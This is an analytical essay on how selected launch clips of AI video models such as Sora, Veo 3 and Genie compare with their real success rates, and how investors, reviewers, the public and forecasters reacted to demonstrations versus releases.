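All the images in "Air Head" came from Sora, and three people finished the film in two weeks or less, which is impressive. But the editing hid one of the model's main weaknesses. The film seemed to show that Sora could keep the same character from shot to shot, which it never did. Selection can't mislead in this way, because a selected clip shows something the model produced at least once.

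### Why 300 to 1 is not a failure rate

Cederberg told fxguide that the team generated perhaps 300 times as much material as it used, though he warned that his math was bad. There are three reasons not to read this as 299 failures for every success.

First, the ratio compares amounts of footage, not numbers of attempts. If an editor uses four seconds of a perfect 20-second clip, the ratio is 5 to 1 even though nothing failed. Second, the team worked as documentary makers do, collecting a lot of material and finding the story in the editing, so a good clip could still have no place in the film. Third, some of the clips they used were failures that someone had repaired.

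The 300 to 1 ratio of generated to used footage is also doubtful. About 90 seconds of Sora footage ended up in the film, so that ratio would mean seven and a half hours of material. Cederberg said the team made "hundreds of generations" of 10 to 20 seconds each. Even 900 clips of 20 seconds would total only five hours, or 200 to 1, and 300 clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of 50 to 1.

The Information's later report that Cederberg needed hundreds of clips to get a single usable one is even harder to believe. If the film had 20 shots and each took 200 attempts, rendering the clips one at a time would have taken at least four weeks. In the interview, which is closer to the source, the total for the whole film was hundreds of clips.

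### Success rates in newer models

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) has since measured how often Google's Veo 3 succeeds at 62 visual tasks. The researchers gave the model a starting picture and an instruction, made 12 attempts at each task, and judged the results themselves. The table shows some of the tasks and the first formula's prediction for ten attempts at the same success rate.

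| Task | Successes in 12 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 | Nearly certain |
| Have robot hands open a jar | 12 | Nearly certain |
| Show each step of rolling a burrito | 3 | 94% |
| Turn a teacup into a mouse | 2 | 84% |
| Roll two metal balls around each other in one hand | 1 | 58% |
| Color a black-and-white photograph | 1 | 58% |

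Twelve attempts give only a rough estimate. One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 38%.

Wiedemer and colleagues distinguish between ability and reliability. Any success suggests that the model can do a task, but only a success rate close to 100% means that it does the task reliably. A launch clip can only be evidence of ability. Veo 3 could turn a teacup into a mouse, but a customer would have needed six attempts on average to get that result.

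They also tested Veo 3 on 50 small mazes, with ten attempts at each. It solved 78% of them at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which is great progress in about half a year. The first formula implies that Veo 3 succeeded in at least one attempt in seven on average, and possibly many more if some mazes were much easier than others. Showing only the 39 solved mazes would have made the model look more dependable than it was.

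The wording of the prompt matters as well. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern, and on random patterns the success rate for a single attempt ranged from 4% to 68%. They conclude that a poor result with one prompt underestimates what the model can do. An expert might get better results, but a new user hasn't had the months that a maker has had to learn which wording works.

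Extra attempts don't help with every kind of error. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to rotate or reflect an object to match an example, it did worse than random guessing. Taking the most common answer from several attempts made the results even worse, because the model kept making the same mistake.

Other researchers also tested Veo 3 and were less enthusiastic. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt six times, with prompts covering 12 kinds of reasoning. Veo 3 could trace a short path through a simple scene, but not consistently, and it nearly always failed on longer routes with many branches. They concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

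The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They used different tasks, and Guo and colleagues asked whether models perform tasks reliably, while the Google researchers mainly asked whether they can perform them at all. It may also matter that the Google researchers work for the company that makes Veo, though they published a long list of tasks it failed, including tying a knot and folding a T-shirt.

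### Retries in paid work

By 2026 film-makers were still discarding most of what they generated. Higgsfield, which offers access to several developers' video models, made a 95-minute fantasy film called "Hell Grind" to show that the technology was ready for features. According to company figures reported by Screen Daily, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generated clips to produce 253 finished shots, or about 64 clips per shot. Love Horror's *‘Hell Grind’ Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer* says the company used Seedance 2.0 and its own models.

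Each prompt gave about 15 seconds of footage, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. The total was therefore about 67 hours for 25 minutes of film, a ratio of roughly 160 to 1. The ratio by number of clips is 64 to 1, because the average finished shot lasted only six seconds. The footage ratio is the better one for comparison with "Air Head".

On that measure, "Hell Grind" involved about as much waste as "Air Head", even though models had improved for two years. But Higgsfield was attempting a much longer film, in which characters had to look the same across hundreds of shots, and its prompts often ran to 3,000 words. People seem to use better models to take on harder projects as well as to make fewer attempts.

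TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (August 2026) describes what the retries are like for ordinary staff. Cao Yun works for a Hangzhou company that is trying to make an animated film for cinemas. After half a year, the company had finished about 20 minutes of it.

To save money, the team tests each prompt at low resolution and makes the expensive high-resolution version only when the result looks right. But with both Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, the high-resolution clip often differs noticeably from the test and has new faults. This is probably because a larger picture needs different starting noise, which makes it a new sample.

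The company now gives each employee a limited amount of computing and counts wasted clips against them in performance reviews, so some employees have gone back to Seedance 2.0. The newer model makes better pictures, but it follows instructions more literally and does worse with vague prompts, so its success rate depends more on the user's skill.

TMTPost also spoke to Xiao Yu, who works for a subcontractor in Zhengzhou. Clients there choose a studio partly by its sample clips. The subcontractor makes these with Seedance 2.5, especially close-ups and large scenes, then makes much of the remaining footage with Seedance 2.0 or a cheaper model. Like the public at a product launch, its clients see samples that may be better than what they will get. These are only two companies, and a reporter looking for problems would find people who had them, but neither account sounds unusual given the success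 rates above.

### Publishing unselected samples

The most direct remedy for selective samples is to publish the model's output for every test prompt. Along with its paper, Meta released unselected Movie Gen clips for all 1,003 of its test prompts, so that other researchers could compare their models with Movie Gen more fairly than Meta had been able to compare Movie Gen with Sora. Anyone can see what the model usually produces, even though hardly anyone outside Meta has used it.

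Outsiders can't verify Meta's claim that the clips are unselected without access to the model. Still, a company that makes this claim can't pick its clips without lying, while one that says nothing about selection can. Meta also wrote the prompts, which could have favored its model, though it deliberately included difficult subjects such as colliding objects and fantasy creatures.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) did something similar from outside in *The Dawn of Video Generation*, publishing more than 8,000 unselected clips from 13 models, made with over 700 prompts and other inputs. They gave no scores because they did not trust the existing automatic measures, and asked readers to watch the videos instead. The researchers observed that results for the same input vary widely, but they published only about one clip per model for each input, which is enough to show typical quality but not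 the extent of that variation.

The collection leaves out Sora because the researchers had no access to it. An outside collection like this can't cover a model while the public has only the developer's word for how good it is.

### Stating the number of attempts

An easier remedy is to print the number of attempts under each clip, such as "best of 5" or "best of 100", so viewers know how much to discount it.

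The number of successes is more informative than the number of attempts. A good clip labeled "best of 20" could come from a model that succeeds every time or only one time in 20, whereas with "3 good clips in 20" a user can estimate how often the model will succeed. Wiedemer and colleagues print a success rate beneath each of their examples, including several at 8%, and developers could do the same on launch pages with almost no extra work.

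A company would also have to count the prompts it gave up on. Otherwise it could report accurate success rates for 50 prompts and leave out 500 others that never worked. The best way to prevent this is to finalize the list of prompts before generating anything, or to let someone else write it.

Users could partly check such claims after release by running each prompt 20 times and counting the successes. They could not have done this with the February 2024 version of Sora, which OpenAI replaced before anyone could buy it.

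### Blind voting sites

On a blind voting site, visitors see two clips that different models made from the same prompt, and choose the better one without knowing which model made which. The site turns the votes into a rating, usually on the Elo scale from chess. On the standard scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its comparisons. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

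These sites remove most of the selection described above, as long as the operator chooses the prompts and takes the first result. Company names can't influence the voters either. The ratings are only relative, though, so the top model may fail on half its prompts if the others fail more often. Voters may also prefer an attractive clip to one that follows the instructions.

The main limitation is that a site can only include models its operator can run, which excluded Sora for most of 2024 and has always excluded Movie Gen.

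A leaderboard can include a model that hasn't been released to the public. Runway (2025) announced its Gen-4.5 model on 1 December 2025 and said it was already first on the video leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The ranking was dated 30 November, so people had been voting on the model's clips before the announcement.

A ranking based on votes is much better evidence than a page of chosen clips, but companies can still choose which results to report. A company can enter a model quietly and mention the result only if it does well, or enter several versions and announce only the best one. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy if the company committed to publishing the result before the votes came in.

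OpenAI could have offered evidence from a blind vote on Sora in February 2024. A few hundred clips made from other people's prompts would have been enough, and Sora's early testers made that many in a few hours.

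## How the public and investors react to a showing and to a release

In February 2024, people who saw OpenAI's Sora clips had to guess how often the model worked and how soon they could use it. After a good demonstration, people may think a tool is closer to ordinary use than it is. If a long wait follows, they may think progress has stopped, even though the developer is still improving the model and rivals are releasing theirs.

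If the first error is common, businesses and investors should react strongly to a showing, and users should be disappointed by the release. If the second is common, people should lose interest during the wait and be surprised when the product arrives. A late reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because someone who sensibly ignores demonstrations until the product is out will also react late.

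### Tyler Perry's studio

Within eight days of the Sora preview, filmmaker Tyler Perry said he had stopped work on an expansion of his studios in Atlanta. The project would have cost $800 million and included 12 new soundstages. Mollman (2024) reports that seeing Sora in action prompted the decision, and quotes Perry as saying that the plan was "currently and indefinitely on hold."

Tyler Perry said that hearing about Sora's abilities was one thing, but seeing them was "mind-blowing", according to TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*. His decision to halt the expansion suggests that a demonstration can change a very large investment more than nine months before the public can use the product. But this is one man's account of his own reasons, and he may have had other doubts about the project.

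It isn't clear that Perry made a mistake by pausing construction. A soundstage lasts for decades, so what video models would be able to do in the 2030s mattered far more to him than whether he could use Sora in 2024. He could still have misjudged how fast video models would improve, because the clips didn't show how many attempts each one took or whether Sora could keep the same character from one shot to the next. Even so, pausing a building project is easier to reverse than finishing it.

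### Adobe's shares

Investors worried about Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere. Eulerpool's *Adobe refers to AI hype as a double-edged sword* reports that Adobe's shares fell almost 10% in the month after OpenAI announced Sora, more than twice as much as the S&P 500's software and services group.

To judge how much of a fall is due to a particular piece of news, economists calculate

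abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

The simplest estimate of the expected return is the return on similar companies' shares over the same period. Software shares fell by less than 5% that month, so about half or more of Adobe's fall was specific to Adobe.

Sora isn't the only possible reason for the fall in Adobe's shares. In December, Adobe had disappointed investors with a forecast that showed little benefit from AI. The share price should already have reflected that forecast when OpenAI announced Sora two months later, but the forecast may have made investors quicker to see AI as a threat. Adobe gave another weak forecast with its results on 14 March, which makes any later fall even harder to attribute.

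SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that day that investors were particularly concerned about OpenAI's "soon-to-be-released" Sora. Sora was still 270 days from release. This looks like the first error, but the clips weren't the only cause, since OpenAI's Mira Murati had just said that Sora might be out in a few months.

Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, argued that video generators would increase demand for Adobe's products because people would need to edit the clips. He also said that making the next "Oppenheimer" from a text prompt was "not going to happen for decades", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Narayen had an interest in saying so, but his point about editing has held up well so far, since the makers of "Air Head" needed a lot of editing to turn Sora's clips into a film.

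By the time Sora came out, Adobe had announced a video generator, in October, but had not fully released it. BNN Bloomberg reported in December that the tool was still in a limited public beta and that Adobe planned to expand availability over the following weeks and months. Investors who had feared in March that OpenAI would overtake Adobe now had some evidence for it, because OpenAI was the first of the two to sell a video generator to ordinary subscribers.

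### Reviewers in December 2024

Scientific American called Sora's videos "startlingly realistic" in February. When reviewers could make their own in December, several compared the results with the videos OpenAI had shown.

The harshest review was probably Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora doesn't feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be*. It reproduced OpenAI's February post, which promised videos of up to 60 seconds. The reviewer wrote that more and more early users seemed unimpressed, and agreed with them.

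The same review said OpenAI had "repeatedly delayed" Sora, but OpenAI had never publicly postponed a release date, and it kept Murati's one firm promise, to release Sora that year. The ten-month wait apparently felt like a series of delays. This is a small piece of evidence for the second error, although believing a product is late is milder than believing the technology has stalled.

VentureBeat found that film-makers' reactions to Sora ranged from impressed to disappointed, with complaints about inconsistent results, the price, and rules against violent or explicit content that applied even to cartoons. Ed Zitron, a public relations agent and longtime critic of AI companies, suggested that Sora had been a "bait and switch", in which OpenAI got favorable coverage for a model it could not reliably provide to the public.

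Zitron had a point about capacity, since OpenAI had to stop accepting new Sora accounts on launch day. But nobody had paid for Sora in February, when OpenAI admitted to many of the model's faults, and people who subscribed in December could find out beforehand that clips would be no longer than 20 seconds. "Bait and switch" goes too far, but it is fair to complain that OpenAI benefited from ten months of publicity for minute-long videos that it never sold.

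Other reviewers were happier. Tom's Guide's *I just went hands-on with Sora* describes OpenAI's launch demonstration as very exciting after months of waiting. An artist with early access wrote in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that he had many doubts but saw clear potential. He thought Sora was best suited for now to short artistic pieces, commercials and experiments.

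Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, published the result of his first Sora prompt, which asked for a pelican cycling along a coastal path. Halfway through the clip, the pelican began cycling in the opposite direction. That flaw would have kept the clip off a launch page, but Willison didn't much mind. He saw Sora as a tool for editing and remixing clips, so he didn't expect a single prompt to produce a usable video.

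His reaction suggests that disappointment depended on what people expected as well as on what they got. Someone who had thought the February clips were typical would have been much more disappointed by the pelican.

The December reviews don't show how misleading the February clips were, because reviewers were using a different model, Sora Turbo. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Christmas event*, warned that it might be worse than the version OpenAI had demonstrated. A bad clip in December could mean that OpenAI had picked unusually good clips in February, or that it had given up some quality for speed.

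Rivals had also raised the standard by December. People who had spent the summer using Kling or Runway were harder to impress, and even the original Sora might have disappointed them. The reviews are therefore consistent with the first error but don't prove it.

These reviews are also anecdotes. Most of the reviewers wrote within a few days of the release, and all of them were among the minority who had early access or managed to get in. Their articles are weak evidence of what an average subscriber thought after a month.

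### Game company shares and Genie

The strong reaction to Google's Genie 3 seems to have come at release rather than at the announcement. Google announced the model in August 2025 and opened it to some American subscribers, as Project Genie, on 29 January 2026. The next day, shares in several game companies fell sharply.

Kachwala (2026), in *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, reported that shares in videogame companies fell over a new Google tool that might disrupt how companies make games. Unity Software, whose software many developers use to build games, closed down 24%. Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users, lost 13%, and Take-Two Interactive, which makes "Grand Theft Auto", lost 8%.

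(Some reports exaggerated the fall. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* says that Unity dropped 35%, but the prices it gives, $38.40 and $27.80, make it 28%. That was also during the day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is Genie 3 a Game Engine Killer?* (2026) gives a slightly lower low of $27.54 and a closing price of $29.10.)

The timing is strange if investors were paying attention in August. They would have known then that Genie 3 could generate a scene for a player to explore, and most of what they learned in January made it look less threatening. Project Genie stopped each scene after 60 seconds and did less than the model Google had announced. An investor who had expected the full version might have bought game shares on the news.

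One explanation is that many investors had missed the August announcement or discounted it as a research project. The release showed that Google was willing to offer the technology to customers, which had been unclear from the announcement. Investors may have cared more about that than about the 60-second limit, which Google could raise later.

But the release was also a new showing. mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets* attributes the fall to a "hype video" rather than to anyone's experience of the product. Subscribers were also posting their own clips, some with copyrighted characters. Most investors couldn't have tried Project Genie that morning, so they were probably judging it by videos, as people had judged Sora.

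Other news may explain part of the fall. Dolphin Research's *Gaming Stocks Rout* (2026) argues that Genie could eventually reshape the industry but was still far from disruptive as a game or a business. It also says that the falls of about 20% in Unity and AppLovin, an advertising technology company, had other causes that day. Unity also sells advertising technology, so bad news for that business could help explain why its shares fell so much further than Take-Two's.

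### Comparing August with January

A fair comparison would need each share's abnormal return on 5 August 2025, when Google announced Genie 3, and on 30 January 2026. If the shares fell about as much on both dates, investors respond to showings as well as releases. If they hardly moved in August, investors either discounted the announcement or overlooked it, and it's impossible to tell which from share prices alone.

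The August measurement would have to cover a very short period, because Unity published its quarterly results on 6 August and Take-Two on 7 August. A longer period would mix the effect of Genie with that of the companies' own news. For January, an analyst would have to allow for the other causes that Dolphin Research mentions and for the possibility that investors had become more nervous about AI in general.

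Even a clear difference would be limited evidence, because shares in the same industry tend to move together, and a bad day for all three is closer to one observation than to three. The size of January's fall suggests that many investors had not fully taken in the August announcement, but confirming this would require the August returns.

Investors can be wrong even when a share price falls sharply. Dylan Becker, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, called the fears "overblown". Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI said investors were overlooking creativity and the value of playing with other people. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that Genie's unpredictable output couldn't replace a game engine, because a game has to behave the same way every time. He said developers would bring generated scenes into Unity and build reliable games from them.

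Game shares fell repeatedly over the following weeks despite these arguments, according to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer*. That could mean investors had seriously revised their view of the industry rather than simply panicked over a video, but several of the companies were also about to report results, which would have moved their shares anyway.

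By October 2026, investors seemed more willing to believe that Unity could benefit from Google's AI. Unity's shares rose 4% when the two companies announced a partnership that lets people make games without coding, while Roblox's fell 4% (Moadel (2026), in *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders*). Both moves are small and may have had other causes, but they fit Bromberg's argument better than the January crash did.

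Genie 4 allows a somewhat cleaner comparison of showing and release. Investors already knew about the Genie models when Google previewed it on 27 October 2026. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it rendered movement more fluidly than Genie 3 and that Google planned to offer it to Ultra subscribers and developers. The release followed 22 days later, which left less time for market sentiment to change. However, Google had already said who would get the model, so the release contained less news than Project Genie's had.

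### What the public thinks AI can do

Surveys can measure beliefs more directly than share prices, and they cover people who don't own shares or review software. The surveys described here are about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about video, voice or music models.

In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, compared its staff's views on AI with those of the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But the two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do.

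*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes a survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

People outside the company did not credit AI with more present abilities than people who build and use it every day did. This is evidence that demonstrations did not badly mislead the public, because if they had, outsiders would probably have given AI more credit than insiders did.

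The comparison between the public and staff at an AI company is far from conclusive. The two groups could agree and both be wrong, and the staff may be too optimistic. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", an option staff didn't have. The researchers left those answers out, so the people least sure about AI didn't affect the comparison. This may make the public look better informed than it is.

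The questions are also about what AI can do, not how reliably it does it. A person could know that AI can make a realistic video without knowing whether it takes two attempts or 200, which a launch page doesn't show.

The researchers repeated the public survey about a month later with 7,613 adults. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question and more than chance would normally produce in samples this large. This suggests that expectations can shift within weeks, but the survey doesn't show whether a demonstration, a released product or something else changed people's minds.

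An earlier survey suggests that the public already had a fairly high opinion of AI. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) how well AI could do 14 kinds of work at the time. The share who thought it was at least as good as people ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research. The survey didn't compare these answers with tests of what AI could do, so it can't show whether people overestimated it.

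Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also found that the public and experts made very different predictions. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, six months after Sora was first shown and before it was released. Together with Anthropic's 2026 survey, this suggests that people disagree more about where AI is going than about where it is now. This is relevant to launch clips because they give viewers an impression of both.

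Using AI may also change how people react to it. In the YouGov survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that people may learn AI's limitations by using it. If so, people might be more alarmed by a product when it has been announced but not released than when they can try it.

But people who are less worried about AI may be more willing to use it. An experiment with a video model could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to view a launch page, watch unselected clips, or use the model for an hour. The researchers would then ask everyone how often a typical prompt produces a usable clip and compare the answers with the measured rate.

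## How the gap affects forecasts of progress

To predict what video models will do in 2028, forecasters need to know how fast the models have improved so far, which requires dating each advance. A model shown long before its release has at least two possible dates, and the choice between them can double the apparent speed of progress.

### How the choice of date changes a trend

Suppose a company announces a model on day *a*₁ and releases it *L*₁ days later, then announces the next model on day *a*₂ and releases it *L*₂ days later. The time between the two releases is

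(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁),

which is the time between the announcements plus the change in the lag. If the lag stays the same, users get everything late but see it improve at the same pace. If the lag shrinks, progress looks faster to users than the announcements would suggest, and if it grows, progress looks slower.

| Models | Days between announcements | Change in lag | Days between releases |
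|---|---|---|---|
| Sora and Sora 2 | 593 | −298 | 295 |
| Genie 3 and Genie 4 | 448 | −155 | 293 |
| Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 | 131 | +38 | 169 |

OpenAI's announcements of Sora and Sora 2 were 593 days apart, but the releases were only 295 days apart, because the lag between announcement and release fell from 298 days to about zero. A forecaster who used release dates would also think that OpenAI's video models and Google's models for generating explorable scenes were advancing at the same rate, though Google's announcements came much closer together.

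OpenAI invited this kind of comparison when it launched Sora 2. It likened the original Sora, which it dated to February 2024, to GPT-1, its early language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Text models took about four and a half years to cover that distance. If the comparison is fair, video covered it nearly three times as fast going by announcements, and more than five times as fast going by releases. (It is also advertising, and nobody has a common scale for the two.)

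A speedup that comes from a shrinking lag can't last, because a lag can't fall below zero. A forecaster would have expected the next Sora around 22 July 2026 by extending the 295-day interval, or in May 2027 by extending the 593-day one. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, so neither forecast could be properly tested.

A change in lag distorts the average interval between releases less when the series includes more models. Only the first and last lags affect the average, and the difference between them is spread over more intervals. If the lag fell from 298 days to zero, the average interval would shorten by about 75 days across five models, compared with 298 days across two.

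The result for Sora also depends on what counts as a release. Sora 2 was open only by invitation at first, so a stricter definition might count from 6 October 2025, when OpenAI opened it to developers at a conference, according to Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* (2025). That gives a lag of six days and an interval of 301 days between releases. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped the invitation codes in four countries on 29 October, for a "limited time only". Counting from then gives a lag of 29 days and an interval of 324.

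None of these affects forecasts much, but geography does. Sora reached Europe on 28 February 2025, after a delay that Altman said was to "comply with regulation", according to The Hindu's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain*. After Sora 2 came out, a user on OpenAI's forum pointed out in *Sora2 availability in EU (DACH)* that the list of supported countries included none in the EU. So for at least a while, a trend based on European release dates had a date for Sora but none for Sora 2.

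### Whether an unreleased model counts

Most careful forecasts answer a written question, and the wording determines whether a model that exists only inside a company is enough for a "yes". On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, a question's price serves as an estimate of the probability of a "yes". One question there is whether AI will be able to turn a prompt into a good full-length film by early 2028. Under its rules, a model that the public can't use counts "as long as it's confirmed to exist."

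That question inspired another on Manifold, about which film prompts AI will manage to follow in 2030. To count, the AI must be publicly accessible and cost less than roughly $100 per film. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a page for developers, lists a price of $0.10 per second of video, so a two-hour film would cost $720 even if every clip were right the first time. A model could therefore meet the first question's criteria years before any model meets the second's.

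In a discussion about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, noticed that one version of the question required the developers to publish the system before the contest began. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* quotes his complaint that this "foolish little real-world obstacle" could turn a true forecast into a false one.

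Requiring that people have access to a system before it counts toward a forecast is harder to justify when the forecast is about what AI can do than when it is about effects on jobs, fraud or film budgets, because most of those effects depend on who can use the system. An access requirement also makes a question easier to settle. Without one, somebody has to decide what "confirmed" means, and a launch page of selected clips is weak evidence that a model can do something on demand.

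The answer to a forecasting question can depend on whether unreleased models count. In January 2024, a forecaster might have written a question about whether an AI would make a realistic one-minute video from a prompt by June. OpenAI's Tokyo clip, made with Sora, would have been enough for a "yes" if unreleased models counted. If the public had to be able to use the model, Sora could not have settled the question by June or at any time since, because OpenAI never sold minute-long clips from a single prompt.

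### Scott Alexander's bet

A bet on image models illustrates how these problems can develop over several years. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a picture together as the prompt describes. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, was bad at this. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this failure showed that such systems lacked something fundamental. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of it.

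Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of the bet. It used five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would make ten images for each prompt with the best model available to them. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern, another writer on AI, would judge.

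Under the terms, either man could use a model himself or "convince someone else who has access to help us", so an unreleased model would count if somebody inside the company was willing to run the prompts.

Alexander declared victory that September in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had announced Imagen in May but did not open it to the public for another year. The company eventually let someone run his prompts on Imagen, with robots in place of the people because the model would not draw human figures. Alexander thought it got the cat, the llama and the basketball right, and scored it three out of five. Parti, another unreleased Google model, got two. DALL-E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion got none.

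He also argued that Google had probably reached this level before he made the bet, since it had announced Imagen the month before. It took him three months to find someone who would run the prompts. This would have been a good argument for dating a capability by its announcement, but the pictures were wrong.

Many readers thought the pictures didn't meet the terms of the bet. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten raters about each picture. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over a llama, because its bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the animal. None thought the robot in the last prompt looked like a farmer or that it was in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should stay on. On 8 October 2022, Alexander used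 Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page to withdraw his claim that he had won.

Surge's objection was to the pictures rather than to Google's secrecy, but its test also gives some evidence of how far ahead the unreleased Imagen was. Raters in a blind comparison preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. A forecaster who ignored unreleased models would have missed a large advance by Alexander's marking, but a small one by Surge's.

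The later attempts went as follows.

| Date | Model | Could the public use it? | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | No | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Yes | 2 (Surge) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Yes | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Yes | 5 (Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won) |

The January 2024 test settled a forecasting question about whether any AI would win Astral Codex Ten's image generation bet by the end of 2023. Edwin Chen of Surge judged the results and ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that neither model had won. Prediction markets had given a 62% chance of a win, and some of their users were furious. Part of their difficulty was predicting how strict Chen would be about a bell. Both models were public, so the test didn't show whether an unreleased model would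 have passed.

Alexander may already have won the bet by the end of 2024. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave the model four out of five, using only four images per prompt. Alexander later scored what were probably the same pictures at three, which would still have been enough to win. But he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On 1 June 2025 a reader made the pictures with GPT-4o, which got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

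OpenAI first showed GPT-4o's image output more than a year before the bet was settled. The terms would have allowed an OpenAI employee to run the prompts in the first week after that, but nobody outside the company knows whether that version would have passed.

In this case, the marking affected the date of success more than public access did. If Alexander's first marking had been right, counting only public models would have delayed Imagen's success by 507 days, from its announcement to its release. The dispute over the marking moved the date by up to three years, from May 2022 to June 2025.

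The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, that this meant AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt that combined several of the old ones. Five prompts are a small sample of everything a person could ask for, so a forecaster should state whether a forecast covers a fixed set of prompts or the full range of possible requests.

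### A price that moved when OpenAI showed Sora

The market on feature-length films, which Alexander had created a year earlier, gives one direct look at how forecasters reacted to a demonstration. After OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, the price rose from about 30% to about 40%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). (The post calls the preview "the release of Sora", although the public would not get it for nearly ten months.)

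This move raised the odds from 3:7 to 4:6, an increase of a bit more than half. That increase would be right for evidence about 1.6 times as likely in a world where AI makes good films by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. The reaction was moderate, and since unreleased models counted, forecasters had no reason to wait for the product.

A forecast of when the public could use Sora would have called for more caution. On the day OpenAI previewed the model, a spokesperson stressed that the company didn't plan to make it broadly available any time soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024).

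Some traders discounted the clips. One, a commenter at Astral Codex Ten who had bet heavily against the film, said Sora was roughly what they had expected. They thought the pictures were very good, but said characters' clothes and hair changed even in simple scenes, and expected this to get much worse in a film with several characters. They also assumed that OpenAI had optimized the model for "a flashy announcement over practicality". Two months later, the makers of "Air Head" reported the same inconsistency.

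The price was 38% in a copy of the Manifold market page from about May 2025, and 26% some time after OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora. One trader, apparently a bot, called the shutdown "a major negative signal". Another responded to the news by saying that nothing indicated that OpenAI would stop researching video models. The second trader read the question better, because it is about what exists, not what is for sale. Still, if companies spend less on video because it loses money, a good film by 2028 becomes less likely.

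The fall doesn't prove that the jump in February 2024 was a mistake, because by then less time was left and other news had come out. The question won't be settled until 2028. The price also depends heavily on the standard of quality. A similar Manifold question that requires only a film about as good as famously bad ones stood at 68%, though not necessarily on the same day as either of the other prices.

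### Models that nobody outside has seen

A forecaster who distrusts demonstrations may count only tools that the public can use. This avoids cherry-picked clips but tends to date advances too late. A public release proves that a capability exists by that date, but the capability may have existed for much longer.

In a few known cases, a developer had a capability for months before announcing it. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't tell the public that it could clone voices until March 2024, at least 15 months later. Until then, even a forecaster who counted every announcement would have missed it. OpenAI also disclosed that the Sora team had been putting themselves into videos "several months" before the company announced Sora 2.

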